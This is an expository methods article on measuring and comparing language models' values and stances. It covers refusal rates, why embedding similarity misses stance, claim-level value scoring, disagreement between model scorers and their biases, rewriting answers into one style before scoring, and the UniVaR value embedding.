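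Models' refusal rates can differ enough to affect a comparison of their answers. In the experiment by Pistilli and colleagues, Qwen accounted for 257 of the 351 refusals and Command-R for 8. Each model received most statements in both the original language and English. If each version counts as a prompt, Qwen refused about 20% of its prompts and Command-R less than 1%. Qwen's share of agreement could therefore have been up to about 20 points higher or lower if it had answered every prompt.

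The refusals also show how easily the mix of topics can affect a simple count. *CIVICS* names LGBTQI rights and immigration as the more sensitive topics because of the number of refusals. LGBTQI rights had the most, with 110, while immigration had 75 and disability rights 64, but it also had many more statements than either. As a share of prompts, refusals were about 6% for all three topics, 5% for social welfare and 1.5% for surrogacy, which had few statements.

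A researcher can compare stances on the questions that both models answered, but this set may leave out the most controversial ones. Forcing an answer would fill the gaps, but it may record a side that the model would not otherwise take. Counting refusals as a separate outcome is often more informative. In the traffic example, A's answers are 70% for and 30% against, with no refusals, while B's are 45% for and 15% against, with 40% refusals. The clearest difference is how often each model takes a side.

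## Does text similarity show whether two models agree?

Embeddings are appealing because they make comparing many texts fast. A model embeds each text only once, and a computer can then compare any two embeddings almost instantly. *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) estimates that comparing every pair among 1,000 sentences takes about 4.5 hours with a classifier that reads two sentences at a time, but about 4.5 minutes with embeddings.

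The usual comparison is *cosine similarity*. For embeddings a and b, each with n numbers, it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) is the length of a. The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for how much a text is about traffic, how much it is about surveillance, and which side it takes. An answer in favour of the congestion charge might be (3, 0, 1) and an answer against it (3, 0, −1). Their cosine similarity is (9 + 0 − 1)/(√10 · √10) = 0.8. An answer in favour of facial recognition cameras, (0, 3, 1), has a similarity of only 0.1 to the first answer, although both are in favour. Topic dominates because its numbers are larger. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which rarely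 have such clear meanings, but topic dominates in much the same way.

Developers typically train text-similarity models by taking a query and a passage that answers it, raising the similarity of that pair, and lowering the query's similarity to the other passages in the batch. Most of those other passages are about something else, so a model can do well by tracking topic alone. That suits a search engine, since someone who looks up "congestion charge" probably wants articles from both sides.

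### Opposite opinions, similar embeddings

In the documentation of their model, *Stance-Aware Sentence Transformers for Opinion Mining*, Ghafouri and colleagues report that a widely used embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, gives "I love pineapple on pizza" and "I hate pineapple on pizza" a similarity of 0.859. Replacing "hate" with "like" raises the score to 0.977. Stance therefore has some effect, but a reader who saw only the 0.859 would not guess that the sentences conflict.

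Even this effect almost disappears in real arguments. Ghafouri and colleagues used arguments from Kialo, a debate website where users mark each argument as for or against a claim. The KL divergence between the similarity scores of agreeing and opposing pairs was 0.004, so the score is nearly useless for telling agreement from opposition. A much larger embedding model, NV-Embed-v1, had the same problem. The original model did far better on simple sentence pairs with blunter contradictions, where the divergence was 3.5. Short examples like the pizza pair therefore make embeddings look more sensitive to stance than they are with real arguments.

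The researchers also searched 2.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress for the statement "Abortion is healthcare". The closest matches included several tweets saying that abortion is *not* healthcare. Of the 129 tweets above the similarity threshold, 31 came from Republicans.

### What counts as a high score?

Jiang and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that language models are converging on the same answers. Part of their evidence was that answers to the same prompt often had a cosine similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated prompts had a median of about 0.11. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that unrelated prompts are too weak a baseline, because any two answers to one prompt share a topic, much of their vocabulary and often a format.

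Among pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models seem to repeat ideas. But a score of 0.8 for one pair is weak evidence that the two answers express the same idea, let alone the same stance.

Plots of embeddings can mislead too. Jiang and colleagues plotted answers to a request for a metaphor about time and described two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Such a plot reduces each embedding to two dimensions, and when Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise, those dimensions kept only 25 to 41% of the variation. They then had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues supplied, from a different set of models, 90.2% used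 a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Similarly, two clusters in a plot of answers about the congestion charge could be supporters and opponents, or they could be answers about traffic and answers about air quality.

### Twenty-five ways to measure similarity

Qiu and colleagues measured similarity in 25 ways to examine what embeddings miss. One is whole-answer cosine similarity. The others cover shared content and wording, vocabulary, grammar, layout, and style, such as emotional tone and stock opening phrases.

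Sentence matching is the most useful alternative for comparing content. It matches each sentence in the first answer to the most similar sentence in the second and averages the similarities, then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages. It uses the same embedding model as the whole-answer score, so any advantage comes from comparing smaller pieces. A third measure, BLEU, comes from machine translation and counts shared sequences of up to four words.

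To see which measures match human judgment, the researchers had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers, with three people assigned to each pair. On the first day they rated overall similarity from 1 to 5. A day later they rated the same pairs separately for meaning (what the answers say) and form (how they are written). The researchers had edited some answers to vary features such as headings and bullet points without changing the content.

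| Measure | Correlation with meaning | 95% interval | Correlation with form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer embedding | 0.417 | 0.220 to 0.586 | 0.140 |
| Sentence matching | 0.606 | 0.462 to 0.722 | 0.263 |
| BLEU | 0.538 | 0.358 to 0.688 | 0.325 |
| Use of lists | 0.161 | −0.053 to 0.365 | 0.590 |

Even counting shared words tracked meaning at least as well as the whole-answer embedding did. But the intervals overlap, so 90 pairs are too few to be sure how the methods rank.

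The ratings were also noisy, with two people's ratings of meaning correlating at only 0.445 on average. The mean of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.71 by the standard formula for averaging raters, so even a perfect measure of meaning would correlate with that mean at only about √0.71 ≈ 0.84. Sentence matching gets fairly close to that maximum, while the whole-answer embedding gets about halfway.

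In one pair, both answers explain what a linear graph is, a set of points joined in a single line. One correctly states that the two end points have one neighbour each, while the other states that every point has two, which would make a loop. The definitions contradict each other, but their embedding similarity was 0.852. People gave the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

### Why compare a model with itself?

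Suppose that models A and B both support a congestion charge in 60% of their answers and oppose it in the rest. If we draw one answer from each model, they will take opposite sides 48% of the time, but two answers from A will do so just as often. The models differ only if answers from A and B are further apart than answers from the same model.

The same applies to any measure of similarity. Two answers from one model to the same prompt share its topic and language, just as answers from different models do, and they also vary at random. They therefore show how much distance to expect when there is no difference between models. Qiu and colleagues build this baseline into an index:

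N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average distance between answers by one model to the same prompt, D_inter is the average distance between answers by different models to the same prompt, and D_random is the average distance between answers drawn at random across all prompts and models. For embeddings, distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so the calculation is

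N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794 ≈ 0.905

and for BLEU it is

N = (0.992 − 0.939) / (0.992 − 0.837) = 0.053 / 0.155 ≈ 0.341

Embeddings had the highest N of the 25 measures. BLEU scores for answers from two different models are much closer to the scores for random pairs than to the scores for two answers from the same model.

The distance between models, 0.176, is 74% larger than the distance within one model, 0.101, yet N is 0.905, which suggests near-perfect agreement. N is this high because random pairs are mostly about different topics, so their embeddings are extremely far apart. If we replace D_random with the distance between different ideas on the same prompt, about 0.29 according to Schaeffer and colleagues, N falls to about 0.6. This figure is rough because the two studies used different embedding models. Qiu and colleagues treat N as a relative ranking of measures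 and report the raw distances alongside it.

The choice of measure can also reverse a trend. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open models from five families, with one release per family per year from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, which suggests they are converging, but the sentence-matching distance rose by 9.6%. Distances within a single model fell on most measures, so newer models repeat themselves more. That would lower N even if the distance between models stayed the same, so the researchers used raw distances to study changes over time.

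### Same content, opposite advice

Neither these measures nor the human ratings isolate stance. People gave a single rating for "meaning", which the instructions defined as covering an answer's main points, recommendations and information. Two answers that raise the same points but give opposite advice could therefore get a fairly high score.

Sentence matching has the same weakness. Suppose A and B both write that the congestion charge would cut traffic, pay for buses and cost commuters money, but A concludes that the city should introduce it and B concludes that it should not. If the first three sentences are identical and the conclusions have a similarity of 0.86, like the pizza sentences, the overall score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.86)/4 ≈ 0.97. More shared considerations would raise the score further.

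The prompts also limit what we can learn about values from the study. Many were requests for jokes, poems, gift ideas or emails, though some were for opinions, such as whether athletes' salaries should depend on their sport's popularity. The researchers discarded refusals, which can themselves be a difference in values. All prompts were in English, and most of the models were small. The high N for embeddings is good evidence that these models write about similar things, but no evidence that they favour the same things.

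### Embeddings that register stance

An embedding model can learn to separate opposing views if its training data include them. Ghafouri and colleagues trained all-mpnet-base-v2 further on Kialo arguments so that its embeddings would be more similar for agreeing arguments than for opposing ones. The similarity of the "love" and "hate" sentences fell from 0.859 to 0.573, while that of the "love" and "like" sentences stayed at 0.971. On debates the model had not seen, the divergence between agreeing and opposing pairs rose from 0.004 to 0.44. In the abortion search, the share of matches from Democrats rose from 76% to 91%, though party is only a stand-in for stance.

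They achieved this by adjusting about 2% of the model's parameters. Adjusting all of them separated stances better (0.71) but made the model worse at measuring general similarity. Its correlation with human ratings on a standard test fell from 0.83 to 0.63, but only to 0.80 when about 2% were adjusted.

*TATA* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) describes an earlier system that used two embeddings. One, trained on 100,000 pairs of news passages, placed passages on the same topic close together. The other grouped passages by stance, whatever their topic. A classifier combined both to predict a passage's stance on a given topic. On topics absent from the stance training data, it reached an F1 score of 0.771, compared with 0.723 for the best previous system.

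Most of that gain came from a newer underlying language model, which scored 0.755 without either embedding. Adding only the stance embedding gave 0.756, and adding only the topic embedding gave 0.760. So a general sense of "for" and "against" helped very little by itself. The system was also only 60% accurate on passages that take different sides on different topics. Chatbots' answers often do this, for example by supporting the charge but opposing the cameras that would enforce it.

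Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested whether newer embedding models can follow an instruction about stance. The query combines an instruction, such as "find arguments attacking", with a claim. Every argument in the collection then falls into one of four groups. If the claim is that a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, the groups look like this:

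| Kind of match | Topic | Stance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Right | Right | The charge would hurt low-paid commuters. |
| Hard negative | Right | Wrong | The charge would pay for better buses. |
| Semi-hard negative | Wrong | Right | Facial recognition would invade people's privacy. |
| Easy negative | Wrong | Wrong | Facial recognition would help solve crimes. |

None of the three models they tested was reliable without further training. Even the best, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which Qiu and colleagues used for their main results, returned an argument for the wrong side 39.7% of the time. Adding a second model that reads the query and the argument together only reduced this to 38.5%.

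Training on hard negatives cut the errors to 2%, but on another set of arguments it raised the share of results with the right stance and the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues call this "topical collapse", in which the model gives so much weight to words such as "supporting" and "attacking" that it gives too little to the subject.

To counter this, they trained on equal shares of the three kinds of negative and had a language model rewrite some arguments to reverse their stance with few changes in wording. On a separate evaluation set, wrong-topic results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 11.7% to 7.8%, and 84.5% of its results were correct. The two smaller models did worse with mixed training, returning wrong-side arguments 23% and 31% of the time, so balancing topic and stance seems to need a fairly capable model.

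A researcher could use a model like this to check whether each answer about the congestion charge is closer to arguments for it or against it. The embedding would then be scoring values, so the researcher would need to check its scores against human labels, as with any other value scorer. The embedding would also have to handle long answers that argue both sides, which are harder than the short, one-sided arguments in these tests. Other approaches extract the opinions from each answer before comparing them, or train a representation on values directly, as Cahyawijaya and colleagues did with UniVaR.

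### Where similarity scores are useful

Ordinary embeddings are best suited to preparing for a comparison of values. A researcher can use them to match conversations by topic, remove near-duplicate questions, or select pairs of answers for a scorer to read.

Even topic groupings need some checking. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, 2026), six experts repeatedly arranged 20 statements about Danish policy problems on a canvas, placing similar ones close together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, embedding models scored 18 to 27 points lower when compared with the experts than the experts did when compared with each other. Models that did worse here also tended to produce worse clusters. Five of the experts worked at the same think tank, which may have made them agree more than other experts would, but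 a second study with six PhD students and statements about US government uses of AI still found a gap of 16 points.

Text similarity is a poor way to compare two models' stances, even if the embedding registers stance perfectly. Suppose model A supports a proposal in a share p of its answers and model B in a share q, and the distance between two answers is 1 if they take opposite sides and 0 if they take the same side. The average distance between answers from different models then exceeds the average distance between answers from the same model by (p − q)². If A supports a congestion charge 90% of the time and B 10%, the excess is 0.64. If they support it 70% and 50% of the time, it is only 0.04. Squaring also removes the sign, so the score can't show which model is more favourable. Counting the stances gives both the size of the gap and its direction.

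## How can free-text answers be scored for values and not for style?

A long answer can contain many stances, and a scorer that reads it all at once may give too little weight to a reversal in the middle. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) changed one sentence in each of a set of Wikipedia passages, for example by adding a "not", and asked seven models to rate from 0 to 100 how similar the two versions were in meaning. Every model gave higher ratings to longer passages. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly perfect ratings to 19-sentence passages whose middle sentence now had the opposite meaning. A scorer may read more carefully if asked for a stance instead of overall similarity, but it is safer to score an answer claim by claim.

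### From an answer to a score

Suppose a model gives this answer to the question about the congestion charge:

> Great question! A charge would cut traffic and clean up the air that everyone breathes. The money could pay for **better buses**. London introduced a charge in 2003. A flat fee is hard on low-paid workers who have to drive, but overall the city should introduce the charge.

The scorer, more often a language model than a researcher, splits the answer into separate claims. It drops "Great question!" and the bold type because they contain no opinion, and the sentence about London because supporters and opponents can both accept it. It then gives each of the five remaining claims a stance on the charge (+1 for, −1 against) and, if one applies, a value from Schwartz's list.

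| Claim | Stance | Value supported |
|---|---|---|
| A charge would cut traffic. | +1 | none |
| A charge would clean up the air that everyone breathes. | +1 | universalism |
| The money could pay for better buses. | +1 | none |
| A flat fee is hard on low-paid workers who have to drive. | −1 | universalism |
| The city should introduce the charge. | +1 | none |

The last step is to combine the claims. The average stance is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, and two of the five claims (40%) express universalism. The claim about low-paid workers counts against the charge but expresses universalism, so a researcher can't work out the values from the stances.

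The average stance of 0.6 is also a little misleading, because the answer backs the charge outright and its average is below 1 only because it mentions a drawback. It is better to record the conclusion (+1) separately from the balance of the arguments, which is the average of the other four claims (0.5).

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, developed an early method of this kind, called Generative Psychometrics for Values. GPT-3.5 Turbo split each text into short statements that reveal what the writer cares about. A second model, ValueLlama, which the researchers had trained for the purpose, then estimated whether each statement was relevant to a given value and whether it supported or opposed that value. If the statement was relevant and took a side, its score was

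w = p(support) − p(oppose)

Otherwise the statement got no score for that value. A model's overall score for a value is the average over the statements that got one. For example, if ValueLlama gives the clean-air claim probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01 for universalism, and the claim about low-paid workers 0.80 and 0.10, their scores are the differences, 0.94 and 0.70, and the average is 0.82.

Because unscored statements don't affect the result, a model that supports universalism once can get the same score as one that supports it in every sentence. The method is therefore better at showing whether a model supports or opposes a value than how much weight the model gives it.

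Ye and colleagues report that human annotators found the extracted statements satisfactory in over 85% of cases. On 200 questionnaire items about values that were not in its training data, ValueLlama judged relevance correctly 90.0% of the time and support or opposition 91.5% of the time, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. But questionnaire items are short and clear. Also, 146 of these 200 supported the value in question, so a scorer that always chose "support" would have been right 73% of the time.

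Ye and colleagues also used ValueLlama to score answers from 17 models. Across the models, scores for neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tended to rise and fall together, while scores for opposing values did not. Questionnaires gave almost entirely positive correlations between values, probably because of response style. However, ValueLlama had learned in training which values go together, and Ye and colleagues suggest that this helped to produce the result. Some of the pattern may therefore come from the scorer rather than the models.

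### How reliable is the splitting?

In *More Is Not More*, Qiyang Yao tested the extraction step in more detail. Yao had DeepSeek v3.2 list the judgments, causal claims and recommendations in each answer, and told it to leave out plain facts, practical tips, social phrases and empty hedges such as "It's complex".

Yao checked 398 of the extracted opinions by hand and accepted 98.2% of them. Claude Sonnet checked a set of 1,851 and accepted 98.4%. When DeepSeek processed the same answers three times, its lists of opinions overlapped by 0.948 on average, where 1 means they were identical. These figures show that the extractor rarely invents opinions and gives consistent results, but they don't measure how many it misses.

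Different extractors agreed less, with an average overlap of only 0.57 between DeepSeek's and Kimi K2.5's lists for the same answer. GPT-5.4-mini split compound claims more finely and found about 16 opinions per answer, compared with 12 or 13 for the other two. Yet DeepSeek and Kimi ranked 20 experimental conditions by diversity of opinion in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.986). The choice of extractor therefore seems to matter a lot for a single answer but much less for averages over many answers, as long as the same extractor is used for all of them.

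Leaving out hedges can also discard part of a stance. If model A writes "The city should introduce the charge" and B writes "It's complex, but the city should introduce the charge", the extracted claims are identical. A researcher who wants to measure the firmness of a stance needs to score it separately.

### Why long answers seem to express more values

Suppose each claim made by model A or model B has a 10% chance of expressing universalism. A makes 5 claims per answer and B makes 15. If the claims are independent, an answer with n claims has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of expressing universalism at least once.

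| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions per answer | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Answers with at least one mention | 41% | 79% |
| Share of claims that mention it | 10% | 10% |
| At least one mention in five randomly chosen claims | 41% | 41% |

Counting mentions makes B look three times as committed to universalism. Marking the value as present or absent in each answer reduces the gap, but B still scores much higher. The gap disappears if the researcher measures the share of claims that express universalism, or draws the same number of claims from each answer.

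An experiment in *More Is Not More* shows that comparing equal numbers of opinions can reverse a result. Yao asked DeepSeek the same questions with and without an assigned occupation, such as teacher, and grouped similar opinions into categories. DeepSeek's answers covered 114 categories per question without an occupation and 107 with one. When Yao drew equal numbers of opinions from each condition, the figures were 60 without an occupation and 80 with one. The answers without an occupation had covered more categories only because they contained more opinions. Yao formed the categories with embeddings, so the counts probably measure the range of subjects better than the range of stances.

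Practical detail lowers a value's share of the claims in an answer, even when the answer says just as much about that value. Suppose A and B make the same two claims about universalism, but A adds three practical points and B adds thirteen. The share is 40% for A and 13% for B. One solution is to divide by the number of claims that express any value, which leaves out the practical points. This keeps the ranking of the values, but it can't show whether one model brings values into its answers more often than the other.

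### Measuring style as well as content

Style is worth measuring too, as long as it gets its own score. *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined what eleven open models wrote about political issues such as reproductive rights and climate change. It scored the content of the text separately from its style, meaning how positive or negative the language was. Under this approach, two models that make the same case for the congestion charge would get similar content scores even if one described drivers much more harshly. The harsher language would show up in the style score, and a reader could decide whether it reflects a value.

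Later researchers have extended this to more languages and models. In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025), models wrote 1,000 headlines for each stance in each language. The researchers sorted the headlines into 15 frames, such as economics, morality, and health and safety, and calculated how often each frame appeared. For the Urdu headlines, they also classified the tone towards the people, countries and organisations named. Because the prompts fixed the stance, a difference in frames between two models can't simply reflect which side each one took.

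Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models to summarise news faithfully or from a centrist, left-wing or right-wing perspective, then scored every summary with the same evaluator. Most summaries scored close to the centre, and Grok 4's varied the most. Using one evaluator for all nine models makes the comparison fairer. But the models tended to call articles centrist when rating their ideology, and an evaluator with the same tendency would make the summaries look more centrist than they are.

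### How much depends on the scorer?

The largest test of whether scorers agree comes from finance. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of calls in which the managers of large American firms answered analysts' questions. All seven models received the same definitions, scales and instructions. Across 13 measures, the correlation between pairs of models in how they ranked the transcripts averaged only 0.52.

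About 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts that were consistent across the scoring models. Another 33% came from some models giving higher scores than others overall, and 32% from models scoring particular transcripts differently beyond that overall difference. If one model scores every answer, its general tendency to score high or low doesn't affect comparisons between answers, but only about 34/(34 + 32), or 52%, of the remaining variation is consistent across models.

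More precise instructions did not improve agreement between the models. Agreement was lowest, at 0.23, on a measure that required them to count specific words, such as names and dates, and divide by the length of the text. The models also agreed no better when both said they were confident.

These measures cover subjects such as uncertainty, climate risk and corporate culture, which are not values in Schwartz's sense. Integrity probably comes closest, with an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.85 for sentiment.

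*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on 1,000 short Russian texts, asking them to choose which of Schwartz's ten values each text expressed. The models chose the reference label 68.3% of the time on average, and the best, Gemma 4 26B, chose it 85.9% of the time. About half of the errors went to a neighbouring value on Schwartz's circle. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. One Qwen model labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence.

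The test was also easier than ordinary scoring, because it used only texts on which ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, the sources of the reference labels, agreed. These made up 34% of the texts that both had labelled. Even on these texts, two people chose the same value only 62.4% of the time, so some of the models' errors are reasonable alternative readings.

To see what such errors do to a comparison, consider only claims about other people's welfare. Suppose that 60% of A's express universalism and 40% benevolence, while B has the opposite shares. With the average error rates above and no other mistakes, the measured shares of universalism are

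A: 0.6 × 0.705 + 0.4 × 0.029 ≈ 43%

B: 0.4 × 0.705 + 0.6 × 0.029 ≈ 30%

The measured gap is about 14 points, smaller than the true gap of 20 but in the same direction, and two identical models would show no gap. This holds only if the scorer makes the same errors on both models' answers. If it makes different errors on A's lists than on B's paragraphs, it can create a gap where none exists, and collecting more answers won't remove it.

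Formatting affects scorers' choices. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models on pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five chose the formatted version in 73 to 97% of a sample of pairs, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The models were judging quality, so formatting may affect value scores less, but it is easy to remove before scoring.

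### Checks on the scorer

Using several scorers reduces the errors specific to each. When Boustanifar and Mansouri averaged the scores from all seven models, the rankings of transcripts reached a reliability of 0.8 on ten of the 13 measures. The score levels reached 0.8 on only five, because they still depended on which models were in the group. Averaging also can't remove errors the scorers share, such as the tendency to read universalism as benevolence.

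Human ratings can reveal errors that model raters share, though people also disagree with each other. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three models rated the stance of 200 free-text answers. The people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.77 and the models' at 0.79. The median human rating correlated with the median model rating at 0.85, and the two were on the same side of neutral for 80.5% of the answers. This agreement is high enough to use model ratings for comparing averages, but not to rely on every individual rating.

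Values seem harder to score than stances, at least when the scorer has to judge how strongly an answer expresses them. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, ratings by people and by a model on a six-point scale correlated at only 0.48. Simpler labels can work better. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two people marked whether each value was present in texts by GPT-4o and, if so, whether the text supported it, opposed it or was neutral. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.81.

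Some of the disagreement arises because people see different values in the same text. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) found this in 32,370 labels that 1,079 people gave to social media posts. A model can predict the average reader fairly well. When *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested one on 4,503 of these posts, its typical error was 1.45, compared with 1.74 for a single human annotator. But the average doesn't show whether readers mostly agree or are evenly divided.

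Researchers should check the reliability of human labels separately for each model they compare. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two people rated 100 answers on a five-point scale for how far each endorsed a limit on human rights. They gave the same rating to 56% of the answers overall, but to only two of the 11 from GPT-4o (18%). With so few GPT-4o answers, the gap could be chance, but a larger sample might show that one model's answers are much harder to score than another's.

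The people and models who score the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements, each with ten different descriptions of the source. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement was 24 percentage points lower when the source was "a person from China" than when the source was hidden. It rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". A scorer that only identifies a stance may be less affected by the source, but there is rarely a good reason to tell it which model wrote the answer.

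*The Culture Within* (2026) used a blind check to test two model judges. Three annotators judged whether answers followed a documented cultural norm, without seeing which model had written them or how the judges had labelled them. The annotators agreed with each judge about 86% of the time, but in most of the disagreements the judge was stricter. The annotators said that 59% of the answers followed the norm, while the judges said 49 to 50%. If the judges are equally strict with every model, this lowers all the scores but has little effect on the gaps between them.

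### Rewriting answers into one style

Hiding the model's name may not be enough, because the style of an answer can reveal which model wrote it, as Sun and colleagues showed with their classifier. One remedy is to have another model rewrite all the answers in the same style before scoring. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested this on judges that favour their own answers. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers of two Llama models in one style, the smaller model's measured self-preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. For a small Qwen model, it fell from 8.4% to 5.9%.

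Rewriting can't correct errors that have nothing to do with style. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 student maths solutions that a model had badly misgraded, keeping the reasoning the same. The model still badly misgraded 88.9% of them. Neither of these experiments involved values, so they don't show how much rewriting improves value scores.

The main objection is that the rewriter may change the stance. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that a rewriter with a positive tone could turn an argument against something into an argument for it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues told nine models to improve people's social media posts while preserving the meaning, and found smaller shifts of this kind. Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable to the subject on every topic except atheism, where it made them less favourable. The other models showed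 broadly similar patterns. The researchers measured stance with embedding-based classifiers, so part of the shift could be an effect of the more polished style on the classifiers.

They describe a simple version of the effect with the formula

y = mx + (1 − m)ν

where x is the stance before rewriting, from 0 (against) to 1 (for), y is the stance afterwards, ν is the stance that the rewriter leaves unchanged, and m is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7. If A's answers have a stance of 0.9 and B's 0.5, rewriting changes them to 0.86 and 0.54, so the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.32. A rewriter that behaves this way makes models look more alike but does not create a false difference, because equal stances stay equal.

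The rewriter should be a model outside the comparison, because if A rewrote B's answers, it might pull them towards its own views. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinions a model expresses directly and the direction in which it shifts other people's posts.

A researcher can test whether style affects the scores by scoring a sample of answers before and after rewriting. If the scores stay the same, style probably wasn't affecting them, and the researcher can use the original answers. If the scores change, either the scorer was reacting to style or the rewriter altered the stance. People who haven't seen the scores can then compare the two versions of each answer. If they see the same stance in both, the scorer was reacting to style, and the rewritten answers are better to use. If they see a different stance, the researcher needs another rewriter or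 should go back to the original answers.

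## Can a text representation be trained to keep values and discard wording?

A researcher can train an embedding to ignore style instead of rewriting every answer in one style. Texts that express the same values would then get similar vectors, even if their wording differs. Cahyawijaya and colleagues built UniVaR (Universal Value Representation) for this purpose and used it to compare models across languages.

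### How UniVaR works

The method starts from the assumption that two sets of factors produce a model's behaviour:

θ = φ(θ_value, θ_other)

Here θ is the model's parameters, θ_value is whatever determines its values, and θ_other is whatever determines its wording, syntax and style. The function φ that combines them is unknown, so nobody can reverse it to recover θ_value, and most companies keep the parameters of their commercial models secret anyway. UniVaR therefore uses the model's answers to learn an embedding that carries as much information as possible about θ_value and as little as possible about anything else.

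1. **Questions.** The researchers compiled 87 values from sources such as Schwartz's theory and the World Values Survey. A language model wrote 50 questions for each value, and the researchers removed the irrelevant ones, which left 4,296. Another model paraphrased each question four times, for a total of 21,480. One question asks whether you would put your own needs or your community's first.
2. **Answers.** They translated the questions into 25 languages and put them to 15 models, each in the languages it supports. This gave 127 combinations of model and language. Because a model's answers can depend on the language, ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese count as having different values.
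3. **Translation.** A translation program turned all the non-English questions and answers into English, so that the embedding could not simply recognise the language.
4. **Views.** The researchers drew two sets of questions and answers from the same combination, which they call views. The questions differ between the views, but the values behind the answers should be the same.
5. **Training.** A network with 137 million parameters, which started out as an ordinary embedding model, learned to give matching views similar embeddings. It trained on answers from eight of the models, and the researchers kept the other seven for testing.

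Training reduces a number called the InfoNCE loss:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

A batch has n pairs of views. The similarity between the first view of pair i and the second view of pair j is s(i, j), and τ controls how much a difference in similarity matters. If each view is much more similar to its own partner than to the other views, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0.

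Suppose a batch contains one pair of views from each of two models, A and B, and τ is 0.1. If matching views have a similarity of 0.8 and non-matching views have a similarity of 0.6, the fraction is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶) ≈ 0.88 for both models, and the loss is −ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13. If all the similarities are 0.8, the fraction is 1/2 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours an embedding that separates A from B.

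### What the results measure

To test UniVaR, Cahyawijaya and colleagues generated new questions from three value surveys and ValuePrism, a dataset about values, rights and duties. The task was to identify, from one question and its answer, the combination of model and language that produced the answer. One method, nearest-neighbour classification, finds the 50 labelled answers with the closest embeddings and picks their most common source. With this method, UniVaR was right 20.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the best ordinary embedding and 0.8% for random guessing.

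The gap was smaller, 18.7% against 11.8%, when the researchers trained a linear classifier on each embedding. So ordinary embeddings contain many of the same clues, but other features, such as topic, have more influence on which answers are close together.

Even an accuracy of 20.4% does not show that UniVaR can tell two models apart in the same language. If an embedding perfectly identified the original language of every answer but contained no information about the models, guessing at random among the models that had answered in that language would give an average accuracy of 25/127, or 19.7%, over the 127 combinations. UniVaR is unlikely to identify languages perfectly, so its embeddings probably contain some information about the models too. But the published accuracy doesn't separate the two, and someone comparing Claude with Gemini in English needs to know how well UniVaR distinguishes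 models within English.

In the researchers' map of the embeddings, answers in the same language cluster together even when they come from different models. Chinese, Japanese and Korean are close to each other, as are German, French and Spanish. The researchers attribute this to shared cultural values, and note that the map resembles one that places countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. Traces of the original language that survive translation could produce some of the same groups. Arabic is also close to Indonesian and Malay, which the researchers attribute to shared Islamic values. Traces of the original language are a less obvious explanation for this group, because Arabic is not related to the other two.

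### Identity as a stand-in for values

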